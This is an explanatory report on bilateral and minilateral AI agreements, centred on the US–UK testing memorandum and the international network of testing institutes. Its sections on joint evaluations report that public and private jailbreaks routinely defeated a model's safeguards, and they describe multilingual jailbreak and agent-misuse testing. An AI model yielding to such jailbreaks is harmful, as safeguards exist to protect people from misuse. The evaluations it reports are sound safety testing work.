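# Bilateral and small-group agreements on AI, and how they relate to wider international forums

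## What these agreements are and which wider forums they sit beside

Bilateral and small-group agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) set out how two or a few governments will work together outside the large international organisations. They cover subjects such as testing new models before release, chip supplies, trade rules and warnings about accidents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, called the two-government kind "the responsive layer of AI safety governance" and listed several. The United States and Britain agreed to test models together in April 2024. Singapore signed with Britain that November, and Canada followed in June 2025. Rivals have made such agreements too. The United States and China affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, will hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed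 on an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI events.

Many of the governments that sign these agreements also belong to larger bodies that do their own work on AI, such as the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the UN. What a small agreement adds depends on how firm its promises are and on what the larger bodies already do.

### Four sizes of agreement

A bilateral agreement is between two governments, or between one government and the European Union. An example is the US–UK memorandum on model testing. A minilateral agreement is between a selected group of roughly three to twelve governments, and others can join only by invitation. An example is the Quad, in which Australia, India, Japan and the United States cooperate on technology and other matters.

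Trade lawyers use "plurilateral" for a deal that only some members of the World Trade Organization choose to join, but the word is also used more loosely for any sizeable group of governments that opt into a scheme. The Global Partnership on AI, a programme for putting shared AI principles into practice, is plurilateral in this looser sense. By the OECD's count, it has had 46 member countries since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. A multilateral forum is open to a wide membership under common rules. The clearest AI example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which every UN member state may attend.

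The distinction between minilateral groups and wider forums is not clear-cut. The G7 is small enough to be minilateral, but governments cite its AI work in smaller agreements as an outside standard, so in practice it serves as a wider forum.

### Memoranda and treaties

Most small AI agreements are joint statements or memoranda of understanding (MoUs). An MoU is a written statement of what governments intend to do together, normally without legal force. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), a set of slides by a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, shows how its wording differs from a treaty's. A treaty has "parties" who "shall" meet "obligations", while an MoU has "participants" who "will" carry out "commitments", and it "comes into operation" rather than "enters into force". Hill also advises drafters to leave binding arbitration out of an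 MoU and send disputes to consultation or negotiation. Many MoUs state expressly that they create no rights or obligations under international law.

An agreement's title is weak evidence of whether it is legally binding. Some states avoid the label "MoU", and Hill warns that others use it for binding texts. Whether an agreement binds depends on what the governments intended, which lawyers infer from the wording, the context and the negotiating history. Lawyers presume that significant agreements between states are binding when there is no sign either way, according to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a widely used article on how international commitments vary in legal strength.

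If a government breaks a treaty, the injured state has a legal claim to reparation and can retaliate proportionately by withdrawing benefits of its own. It has no legal remedy for a broken MoU, though it can complain, appeal to shared norms and apply political pressure.

Parliaments also have less say over MoUs than over treaties. The UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that British ministers must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The House of Commons can then delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. Ministers need not even notify Parliament of an MoU, and the Commons has no established route for debating one, although some MoUs commit public money. The Inner Temple Library, a London law library, adds that Britain does not routinely publish its MoUs or register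 them at the UN. The British AI memoranda that outsiders can read are therefore those a government chose to release.

An MoU is also easier to leave than a treaty, mainly because a government that stops complying without notice may disappoint its partner but does not break the law, as it would under a treaty. The exit clauses themselves can be similar. One of Hill's sample texts lets either side end the arrangement on six months' written notice, and many treaties have a similar clause.

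Governments accept this weakness for practical reasons. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of AI governance, points out that non-binding texts are quicker to adopt and easier to adapt as the technology changes, and that they attract more participants because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance. These reasons also help explain why most of the wider forums use non-binding texts.

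### The wider forums

The OECD AI Principles are the oldest of the common reference points. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted them in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from them a month later, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the OECD principles, governments should promote AI that serves inclusive growth, respects human rights and democratic values, and is transparent, safe and accountable. The principles are not binding, and non-members may also adopt them. White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 adopting governments in July 2021. Since July 2024, the Global Partnership on AI has worked with the OECD to put the principles into practice.

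The G7 Hiroshima Process began in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group. The group's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, together with the EU. In late October 2023 they adopted what *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025) describes as a non-binding code of conduct for AI developers, so it addresses companies more than states. A Friends Group has extended the process to other governments since May 2024. In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) still counted Hiroshima among the main international venues for AI governance.

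The AI summits have no fixed membership, and each host decides whom to invite. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea (2024), France (2025) and India (Delhi, 2026). The hosts seek signatures for non-binding declarations, and support varies from one summit to the next. In Paris in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain declined to endorse, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

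Only one of the wider forums has produced a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including non-European states such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay, but not China or India. It listed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had earlier given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The convention needs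 five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Each party can choose how to apply the treaty to private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

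The UN came last, creating two bodies by consensus in a single General Assembly resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its remit excludes military AI. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political body, open to all UN member states, and first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, puts the number nearer 170. The next session is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The UN says explicitly that neither body regulates or enforces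 anything. *Dialogue as Governance* describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare the G7, G20 and OECD approaches, argue over them and perhaps make them compatible, rather than as a replacement for those processes.

As of October 2026, then, none of these forums had a binding rule on AI in force.

### How strong is the promise?

Abbott and colleagues grade international commitments on three measures, each of which runs along a scale.

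| Measure | Question to put to a clause | Weak end | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Do the governments accept a legal duty? | They expressly deny any intention to be bound | An unconditional duty in treaty language |
| Precision | How clearly does the wording define the conduct? | Nobody can determine whether conduct complies | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain |
| Delegation | Does a third party have authority to interpret or apply the terms, or to settle disputes? | The governments bargain among themselves | A court or agency makes binding decisions |

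The three measures vary independently. In the Vienna ozone convention of 1985, governments took on binding duties, but in language so general that it required little of them. In the Montreal Protocol two years later, they added precise rules but still gave hardly any authority to a third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe, has fairly exact terms, though its drafters disclaimed legal force. Abbott and colleagues put the G7 at the bottom of their table, low on all three measures.

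They weight obligation most heavily, then delegation, then precision. That order is not much help for small AI agreements, because an MoU is by its nature low in obligation and rarely gives a third party any power. MoUs differ mainly in precision, and the useful threshold is just above the bottom of that scale. A substantive commitment is a promise precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the governments kept it.

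Abbott and colleagues caution that a precise rule need not be a demanding one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" and ignore a 55-mile-an-hour limit. They also caution that the three measures describe only an agreement's text. They deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether stronger legal form improves it. Assessing what governments delivered therefore requires separate evidence of the joint tests they ran, the reports they published and the meetings they held.

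### Refer to, substitute for, undercut

An agreement can stand in three relations to a wider forum, and each calls for different proof.

Governments *refer to* a forum when their agreement cites its work, applies it or feeds into it. A mention in the preamble is the weakest evidence of a connection, because it doesn't oblige the governments to do anything. A reference is stronger evidence if an operative clause depends on the forum's definition or standard, so that deleting the reference would change what the governments have to do. The strongest evidence is a document the governments sent to the forum, or a forum standard that began as their joint work.

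An agreement *substitutes for* a forum when it does a job that the forum could do but does not. To show this, a report must establish that the forum's members could plausibly take on the job and, from the forum's record, that they have not done so. A promise that nobody has carried out does not count as a substitute.

An agreement *undercuts* a forum when it contradicts the forum's rules, draws effort away from it or limits what its members can agree there. These forums have no binding AI rules in force, so outright legal conflict is hard to find and most of the evidence has to come from how governments behave. Relevant signs would be a clause that conflicts with a standard the same government has endorsed elsewhere, staff or money moved from the forum to the smaller group, or a delegate who cites the smaller agreement as a reason to block a common text. Timing alone is not evidence that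 an agreement undercut a forum. For example, the United States and Britain declined the Paris declaration ten months after they signed their memorandum on testing, but this does not show that the memorandum influenced their decision.

One agreement can do more than one of these things in different clauses. It can also do none of them.

### The test on an invented clause

Suppose two governments sign this:

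> The Participants intend to cooperate on the safety of advanced AI models, consistent with the OECD AI Principles.

The clause ranks very low on obligation, because "Participants" and "intend" are the vocabulary of an MoU. Its precision is the lowest possible, since one phone call a year or a hundred joint tests might equally count as cooperation, and no outsider could show a breach. It delegates no authority. Its reference to the OECD is weak, because deleting the last six words would not change what the governments have to do. The clause neither substitutes for a forum nor undercuts one, because it does not accomplish any specific task.

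Now a sharper version:

> Each Party shall send the other the results of its safety tests on any new AI model at least ten days before the model's public release, and shall send a yearly summary to the UN Scientific Panel. An arbitrator the Parties have named in advance shall settle any dispute by binding ruling.

"Party" and "shall" point to a legal duty, unless a disclaimer elsewhere in the text cancels it. If such a treaty needed ratification, British ministers would have to lay it before Parliament. Precision is high but not complete. The text specifies a deadline, a recipient and what to send, but the two sides could still argue over whether an updated model is "new", and a government that runs no tests has nothing to send. Binding arbitration is strong delegation, ranking third from the top of the seven levels of dispute settlement that Abbott and colleagues list.

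The yearly summary refers to a wider forum, and anyone can check this by asking the Panel. The exchange of results before release would, once running, substitute for a wider forum. The UN's experts review existing research and governments at the Dialogue share practices, but neither body passes confidential test results between states. The clause does not undercut the UN, but it would if the governments dropped the summary and added a promise never to show the results to anyone else, because they could not then join a common pool of test results if UN members ever proposed one.

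Rewriting the sharper clause as an MoU takes only a few edits. "Parties" becomes "Participants", "shall" becomes "will", and the arbitrator is removed. Obligation and delegation fall to the bottom of their scales, but precision stays the same. The clause is still a substantive commitment, although outsiders can check it only if the governments show them the dates on which the results were handed over.

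## The US–UK agreement on testing AI models

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. It set up a partnership between two new government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, or simply AISI). Both test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The American institute is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had tested unreleased models from two leading companies and published results by which the agreement can be judged.

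### What the two governments promised

The day after the signing, the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note of the memorandum's "key elements". The note has no exit terms and no statement about legal force, though the full memorandum may have both. It uses the verb "intend" throughout, which is standard MoU language.

Under the first specific item, the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that testers give a model to find out what it can do. This aim has no defined end point, so an outsider could not tell when the institutes had reached it.

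The next item, "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", is the only one that includes a number. That makes it a substantive commitment, but it is easy to meet because one test is enough, there is no deadline, and the institutes need nobody's permission to test a model that the public can already use.

The institutes also intend to collaborate on technical research into frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and to "explore personnel exchanges". Discussing exchanges would be enough to meet the second aim, even if no staff moved. They intend to share information across all their activities, but only in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. The condition about contracts is important because the institutes get unreleased models from private companies, and a confidentiality term in a company's contract would limit what one institute could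 pass to the other.

The two governments also remain committed to building similar partnerships with other countries, and they intend to work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing.

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* summarizes the memorandum in one sentence, which says the institutes agreed to "share model access" as well as research insights. The government's note does not list model access. The phrase may loosely paraphrase the information-sharing clause or reflect something in the full text. The difference became important in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British testers.

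The note says that both governments announced their institutes in November 2023 and confirmed that they meant to work together, but it does not name the Bletchley summit held that month. Michelle Donelan, the British minister who signed the memorandum, made the link explicit two weeks later. In a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), she wrote that the institutes would "follow through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley. She had launched the British institute at that summit, so both the memorandum's purpose and one of its two partners came from Bletchley. She also promised to carry the work into "existing multilateral fora", and named the Seoul summit of May 2024.

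### The joint tests of late 2024

Within three months of the agreement, the institutes were sharing results, though only the UK institute was testing at that point. In its documentation for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, Anthropic wrote that the UK's AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute.

US AISI and UK AISI both tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November. The evaluation was only partly joint, since each institute ran its own tests and the two then worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They covered the same four subjects and compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already available.

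In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers gave it a task and software tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it in a sealed environment and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit. Staff first ran a trial set of tasks to find and fix faults in their own prompts and environments that might be lowering the model's performance, then ran the full set.

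| Subject | US AISI's findings | UK AISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Without tools, well below human experts on all but one group of multiple-choice research questions; with tools, above them on questions about DNA and protein sequences | Not published |
| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (best comparison model: 35%) | Solved 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks (best comparison model: 29%), from a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
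| Software and AI development | Scored 57% on improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the most that humans had achieved (best comparison model: 48%) | Solved 66% of software engineering tasks (best comparison model: 64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks defeated them in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely defeated them |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On the American hacking test, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40. The institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The American and British hacking scores also cannot be compared directly, because the institutes used different challenges and reported different levels of difficulty.

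The safeguard results show more clearly what a second tester adds. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the British testers added some they had developed privately, and both kinds worked. Two teams using different attacks reached the same conclusion, which is stronger evidence than either could have produced alone.

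The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release but did not judge whether it should go ahead. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their technical report that nobody should take the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate to release. They called the findings preliminary and noted that they had had access to the model for only a limited period. Ordinary users, with more time, would probably find better ways to use the model and to get past its safeguards.

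In their second joint test, US AISI and UK AISI evaluated OpenAI's o1, whose preview version had served as a comparison in the Anthropic test. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the finished version, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) follows the structure of the first report and adds a separate passage on the limits of the results.

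The institutes had promised one joint test on a public model. They carried out two on unreleased models, which is harder because the developer has to agree. They also compared the new Claude with models that were already public, so they arguably kept the promise even on a literal reading of "publicly accessible".

### Access depended on the companies

The memorandum's published terms do not require companies to provide models for testing. In their first technical report, the institutes said they planned to test Claude further after its release only "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". Each institute had its own arrangements with the developers, and the memorandum governed only what the two institutes then shared with each other.

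The British side of this is especially weak because AISI relies on the goodwill of developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it one would require legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so their goodwill is also open to pressure from the US government, the other party to the memorandum.

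### From "safety" to "secure AI innovation"

In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials AISI, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The new names appear in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed on 18 September 2025. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. Only the last of the eight items on AI concerns the institutes. In the accompanying announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, the White House says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

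| | April 2024 summary | September 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of advanced AI | "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" |
| Testing | A shared approach to evaluations and at least one joint test | "best practices in metrology and standards development" and better understanding of the most advanced models |
| Staff | "explore personnel exchanges" | "exchanging talent" |
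| Information | Share across all activities, within the law and contracts | No item for the institutes |
| Other governments | Similar partnerships, and international standards for safety testing | None mentioned in the part on AI |

The 2025 text still covers the institutes' technical work through its reference to metrology, the science of measurement, and its wording on staff exchange is slightly firmer. But it drops the joint test, the only promise about the institutes that an outsider could check, so it is less precise than the 2024 text.

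The word "safety" does not appear in the part of the deal on AI, although in the part on nuclear power both governments support "the highest standards of safety". The omission may have little effect on testing, because three of the four subjects that the institutes tested in 2024 (biology, hacking and safeguards) were mainly about deliberate misuse, and a security institute could keep testing them without changing its methods.

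The change is clearer in how the two governments planned to deal with other countries. In 2024 they meant to work with them on testing standards. The 2025 list on AI instead includes promoting American and British exports of chips, data centres and models, an aim that fits with US technology deals with Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

The Technology Prosperity Deal did not cancel the 2024 memorandum. Under a closing clause, nothing in the deal is intended "to alter or affect any existing agreements" between the two governments. The memorandum therefore did not depend on the deal, which soon ran into trouble.

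### The trade condition and the pause

Unusually, the testing deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement that the two governments reached in May 2025. The testing deal's text does not define substantive progress, set a date for it or specify who judges it.

This let either government stop without formally withdrawing. Withdrawal requires written notice and takes 180 days unless the two sides agree on another date. A government that considers progress on trade too slow can instead treat the deal as not yet in operation. The two sides also planned a ministerial working group within six months and a formal review within twelve, but these deadlines depend on the same condition because both periods begin only when the deal becomes operative. Like the earlier memorandum, the deal was a statement of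 intentions, and this time the governments expressly ruled out legal obligations and any commitment to spend money.

The United States used this opening to suspend the technology deal in December 2025. Officials confirmed the suspension in the middle of the month and suggested that Washington was using the deal as leverage in the trade talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on the trade deal, TechInformed reported.

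None of the disputes was about testing AI models. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a think-tank analysis written days later, identifies three:

- Britain's Digital Services Tax takes 2% of certain revenues from search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. It raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American companies.
- British food rules ban chlorinated poultry and hormone-treated beef, which keeps out much American produce.
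- The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. American officials were reportedly worried about these fines and about proposed British restrictions on chatbots.

Washington appeared to be holding up the technology deal over food rules that the trade deal had left in place. In the trade deal's general terms, TechInformed notes, the two governments had affirmed that imported food must meet the importing country's health standards. Britain had also agreed to let in 13,000 tonnes of American beef duty-free.

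Talks restarted in February 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as still "partial" in late October. The two sides had still not agreed on the digital tax and online safety. After Trump threatened a 100% tariff, Andy Burnham's new British government signalled in August that it might reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Kirkwood cites a report that Britain would rather replace the tax with an international scheme, once one exists, than abolish it. Companies have meanwhile abandoned some of the investments they announced alongside the deal.

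### Cooperation during the pause

The institutes kept working together while the deal was suspended, though the public evidence is less detailed than for 2024. Fattahi judged in December 2025 that the suspension removed the structure meant to deepen cooperation on AI safety but did not end that cooperation. That seems about right, although the structure had never come into operation.

In July 2026, seven months into the pause, both countries belonged to the ten-member network of testing institutes that completed its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Their shared membership is modest evidence about the bilateral partnership. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, provides more direct evidence. It describes three years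 of testing and researching frontier models in partnership with industry and "other technical authorities", and gives the institute's American counterpart as the example. The passage confirms a working relationship but does not date any particular joint test.

The British institute called its partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, yet another name. By November the American side was using the abbreviation CAISSI, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which is the likely reason for the change.

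A more serious interruption was unrelated to the trade dispute. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and explained why the US should go first: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and made it available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

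The two governments were still cooperating on other matters that week. Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, and their defence ministries were setting up a separate partnership on military AI. That partnership does not involve the testing institutes, and the British government had published no timetable, budget or list of projects for it, as Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted.

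The US government soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access.

Seventeen days can matter because the value of this kind of testing depends on its happening before release. In 2024 both institutes examined Claude during the same limited period. If American testers must finish first, the British may have little or none of that period left. The published terms of the 2024 memorandum offered no protection against this, because they cover what the institutes share with each other, not what the White House asks of a company. If the full text does promise to "share model access",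 the White House's request conflicted with it. Either way, dependence on American companies visibly harmed British testing, while the trade pause did not.

### Does the agreement refer to, substitute for or undercut wider forums?

The 2024 memorandum has only weak links to wider forums. Its most useful outward-looking term is the intention to work with other governments on testing standards, but the published version of that term names no forum. A minister linked the memorandum to Bletchley and Seoul in a statement to Parliament, which is not part of the agreement. The best evidence of a practical connection is the guidance that the wider network completed in 2026, but eight other members also took part, and nothing shows that the guidance began as American and British work. The 2025 deal has even weaker links. It includes plans to work through international standards efforts on quantum technology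 and 6G telecommunications, but no equivalent for AI.

The case for calling the agreement a substitute for wider forums rests on the two tests of late 2024. Government experts from the two countries examined unreleased commercial models and compared their findings, which neither the summits nor the OECD was doing. A wider forum might not have been able to do this, because it would have needed technical staff, and companies would have had to trust many more governments with unreleased products. The most plausible candidate, the network of testing institutes, was founded only in November 2024, the same month the first joint results came out. The two countries were therefore mostly doing work that no larger body was ready to do. The 2025 clause is not a substitute, because it does not promise a joint test and the deal containing it has been stalled since December 2025.

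There is no good evidence that either agreement weakened a wider forum. Neither published text forbids the institutes from sharing their methods or results with others, and both countries stayed in the network throughout the trade dispute. The White House's request of September 2026 is the closest to an example, because a rule that Americans must test models first would also delay any international group that wanted to examine them. But the White House made that request directly to the companies and needed neither memorandum to do so.

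## Britain's agreement with France and the ten-member network of testing institutes

On 29 February 2024, a month before it signed the memorandum with Washington, Britain announced a much more limited agreement with France. Under it, AISI would work with Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. That November both countries joined a network of ten testing institutes, where most of their visible joint work on AI safety has taken place.

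### The partnership with France

The published terms only state a purpose. According to the UK government's press release *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024), AISI and Inria were to "jointly support the safe and responsible development of AI technology". UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* is one sentence long and adds only that the partners want to advance safety research. Neither text contains a task, a deadline or a promise to test anything, so an outsider could not tell whether the two sides kept the agreement.

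The £800,000 that ministers announced the same day went instead towards wider joint research and British–French bids for grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The ministers also endorsed DSIT, MESR and MEAE's *Joint Declaration for cooperation over Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), an agreement between Britain's science ministry and the French research and foreign ministries. It covers science in general and does not mention AI. Its one firm step is a committee that meets every two years. The other activities, such as workshops, visits and exchanges of documents, are optional, since the declaration lists them after the words "may include".

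The partnership's output is hard to find. When the two governments held a summit in London on 10 July 2025, AISI committed to "further technical workshops" on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *UK and France partner on navigation systems to protect critical infrastructure*. The word "further" implies that some had already taken place, but the announcement mentions no joint test or paper from the partnership's first sixteen months.

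By then AISI had a different French partner, INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* describes INESIA as a way for Inria, the national testing laboratory, the cybersecurity agency and a group of digital-regulation experts to follow a common strategy without creating a new legal entity, and as France's contribution to the network of institutes. DG Trésor (2025), the French treasury department, counted the link between INESIA and AISI among the partnerships the two countries formalised at the summit. The UK government's *UK-France Leaders Declaration* mentions neither institute. On AI, the leaders promised to partner their supercomputers and start-up incubators and to combine the strengths of their universities.

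That computing partnership is easier to check than the one on safety. It links the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing with GENCI, the French national computing body, and Britain has since committed nearly £900,000 to it, according to Digital Watch's *UK and France launch AI partnership to transform health research*. At the time of the summit, Inria also signed an agreement with University College London for a joint AI research centre.

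### The Paris statement

Five months before that summit, Britain had refused to sign the declaration that France put to other governments as host of the Paris AI summit. China and India both signed. Twycross (2025), a British minister, later gave the official reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the Paris summit.

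Not everyone accepted this. The fact-checking charity Full Fact published *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). On the day, Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned earlier reports that Britain would stay out after the United States objected to the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports are consistent with Britain following Washington but do not prove it, and Twycross did not mention American objections.

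Britain's refusal to sign in Paris on 11 February 2025 did no visible damage to the technical work. The day before, AISI and its partners had published the first account of a joint test in which France took part, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The British and French institutes then agreed to hold more workshops that summer. The partnership with Inria does not explain the refusal, since its published terms do not address what Britain could sign in Paris.

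### Why pairs became a group

In February 2024 Britain already counted the American institute and the government of Singapore as partners. In May it announced a similar agreement with Canada, which the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) described as part of a "growing network" of institutes that built on the Bletchley declaration.

Bilateral agreements become impractical as the number of institutes rises. Linking every pair among *n* institutes takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, so ten institutes need 45, and an eleventh would add ten more. Britain could have signed agreements with only the other nine, but the remaining 36 pairs, such as France and Japan, would have had no direct link. Even all 45 agreements would not have given the institutes a common way to run tests.

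The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding text was the Seoul Statement, in which governments said they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not get seats of their own, and Kenya joined instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair.

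The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". The wording is loose even for a text of this kind. Members "plan to work towards" common testing practices, and this work "may include" joint exercises "as appropriate". The statement contains no substantive commitment by the standard used for the US–UK memorandum, which did promise one test.

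The launch also brought funding for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists more than $11 million. About $7 million of this was from the United States, South Korea and Australia, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian programmes. Charitable foundations and an industry-backed fund pledged the rest.

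The network's membership had not changed by July 2026. China is still not a member, although it attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) noted when the United States announced the network's launch. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is not a member either. Kenya is the only developing country among the ten, and no Latin American country belongs.

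### Three joint tests

The members have run three exercises together. All three were mainly about how to test, and the scores were secondary.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Named participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore; others gave input |
| Second, published February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea |
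| Third, published July 2025 | Six, all anonymous: four tested as agents, two used as judges | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and hacking | The same nine |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the network's first exercise, in which three institutes gave the same model the same public tests and got different scores. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team measured 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and records and traced the gap to small differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer they allowed. After Singapore corrected for these, its score rose to 96.2%.

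A second gap, on reading comprehension, came from how the teams prompted the model. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With the British team's basic instructions, it scored 73.3. Neither team had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. If two governments had published those figures for two different models, readers would probably have concluded that one model was better. The teams knew that the maths and reading tests were too easy to distinguish between good models, but used them because they were studying the procedure.

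In the second exercise, the institutes tested safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* how they translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model then rated each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the ratings. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

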